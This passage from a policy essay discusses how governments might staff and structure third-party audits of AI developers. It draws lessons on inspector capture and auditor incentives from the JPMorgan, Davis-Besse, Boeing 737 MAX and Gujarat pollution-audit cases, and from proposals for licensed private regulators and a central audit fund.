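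Companies have a serious security concern. Goyal and colleagues note that outsiders can extract training data or copy a model's abilities with only ordinary query access. Evaluators who work on the company's own computers, with every action logged, may be safer than a government laboratory that holds its own copy of the model, but each evaluator is still another person whom a foreign intelligence service could bribe or deceive. A sensible arrangement would limit the number of evaluators and vet them as thoroughly as employees with the same access. It could also withhold any access that a particular check doesn't need, since the experiments on audit access found that deeper access sometimes adds little.

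### What resident inspectors have missed elsewhere

The usual objection to embedded evaluators is capture, meaning that inspectors who spend years with a company come to adopt its point of view. Other industries have had trouble with both resident inspectors and inspectors on the company's payroll.

American bank regulators have long kept teams of examiners at the largest banks. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on trades by its Chief Investment Office. The Federal Reserve's inspector general reported in 2014 that staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had recognised risks in that office years earlier and proposed examining it, but had not done so. The inspector general attributed this partly to a reorganisation in which the supervisory team lost much of its knowledge of the bank. The examiners had the access they needed, but nobody made sure that the examination happened.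 A list of what was left unexamined, with a named official responsible for it, might have helped more than placing another examiner at the bank.

Resident inspectors can also see a warning sign without recognising it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at nuclear power plants. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large cavity into the lid of the reactor vessel. Two years later, the Government Accountability Office concluded that inspectors had known of signs of leaks and corrosion but hadn't understood their importance or fully reported them.

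Experience in aviation suggests that people who check a product may face pressure when its maker pays them. The FAA lets some Boeing employees carry out certification work on its behalf. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents in this role reported perceiving potential undue pressure, according to a congressional investigation of the 737 MAX. These employees knew the aircraft far better than an outsider could, but they worked for a company that wanted it approved.

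Regulators can rotate inspectors to keep them from growing too close to a company, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally limits how long its inspectors stay at one plant. But the JPMorgan case shows that new examiners know less about what worried their predecessors. A second team that never works at the company could review the resident inspectors' notes and follow up some of the warnings they had dismissed. Goyal and colleagues describe a similar choice for AI, between a few embedded evaluators with a lot of access and many outside auditors with more independence but less access. Experience in banking and nuclear power suggests using both.

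A METR researcher's weeks inside Anthropic led to an unflattering published result, but capture usually takes longer than that.

### Private regulators with a government licence

Governments may not have enough experts of their own. Bodkin and colleagues report that Hadfield and Clark (2026) want governments to require AI developers to have their compliance verified by government-licensed private regulators. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2019) describes an earlier version of this idea, in which the government sets the outcomes it wants, licensed private regulators devise ways to achieve them, and each developer must buy the services of one of them.

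Private regulators would mainly improve the choice of audit criteria. They could pay enough to attract people from AI companies, and could add a test for a new capability within weeks, whereas legislators may need a year. The government would still have to check the regulators, but it would need fewer specialists than if it did all the testing itself.

Developers may choose the most lenient regulator, much as banks could choose among rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid government-recognised agencies to rate mortgage securities and could take their business elsewhere if they disliked a rating. The agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later collapsed. A government can threaten to withdraw the licences of lenient regulators, but only if it repeats some of the checks itself to find out which ones they are.

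There is good evidence that paying auditors differently helps. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment in Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For some factories, the researchers instead had auditors assigned at random and paid a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less.

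Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier developers pay into a central fund. It suggests that the Frontier Model Forum bring together the founding members and provide the initial money. A fund would make an auditor's next contract depend less on a favorable report, but the Gujarat auditors were also assigned at random and had their measurements repeated. If an industry body ran the fund and let companies choose their assessors from it, much of the benefit could disappear. Language models are also harder to assess than chimney smoke, so repeat checks would cost more and settle fewer disagreements.

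Every version of these plans needs skilled evaluators. If a government placed five evaluators in each of the six companies in the White House accord and moved them on after two years, it would need 30 specialists at a time and 15 new postings a year. That is feasible for a national government, but AI companies, safety institutes and now state legislatures also want these specialists. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), made up of nine countries and the European Union, calls third-party evaluators "crucial" to trusted adoption of advanced AI. Lawmakers who want mandatory audits are still learning what evaluators do, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

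UK AISI reports that France's AI evaluation institute advises evaluators with limited time, computing power, access and expertise to establish first which decision a test will inform. Following that advice, a government with few evaluators should assign them to tests whose results could still delay a deployment. It could start the exclusion lists and audit cards immediately, because the officials and auditors who would write them already have the information.
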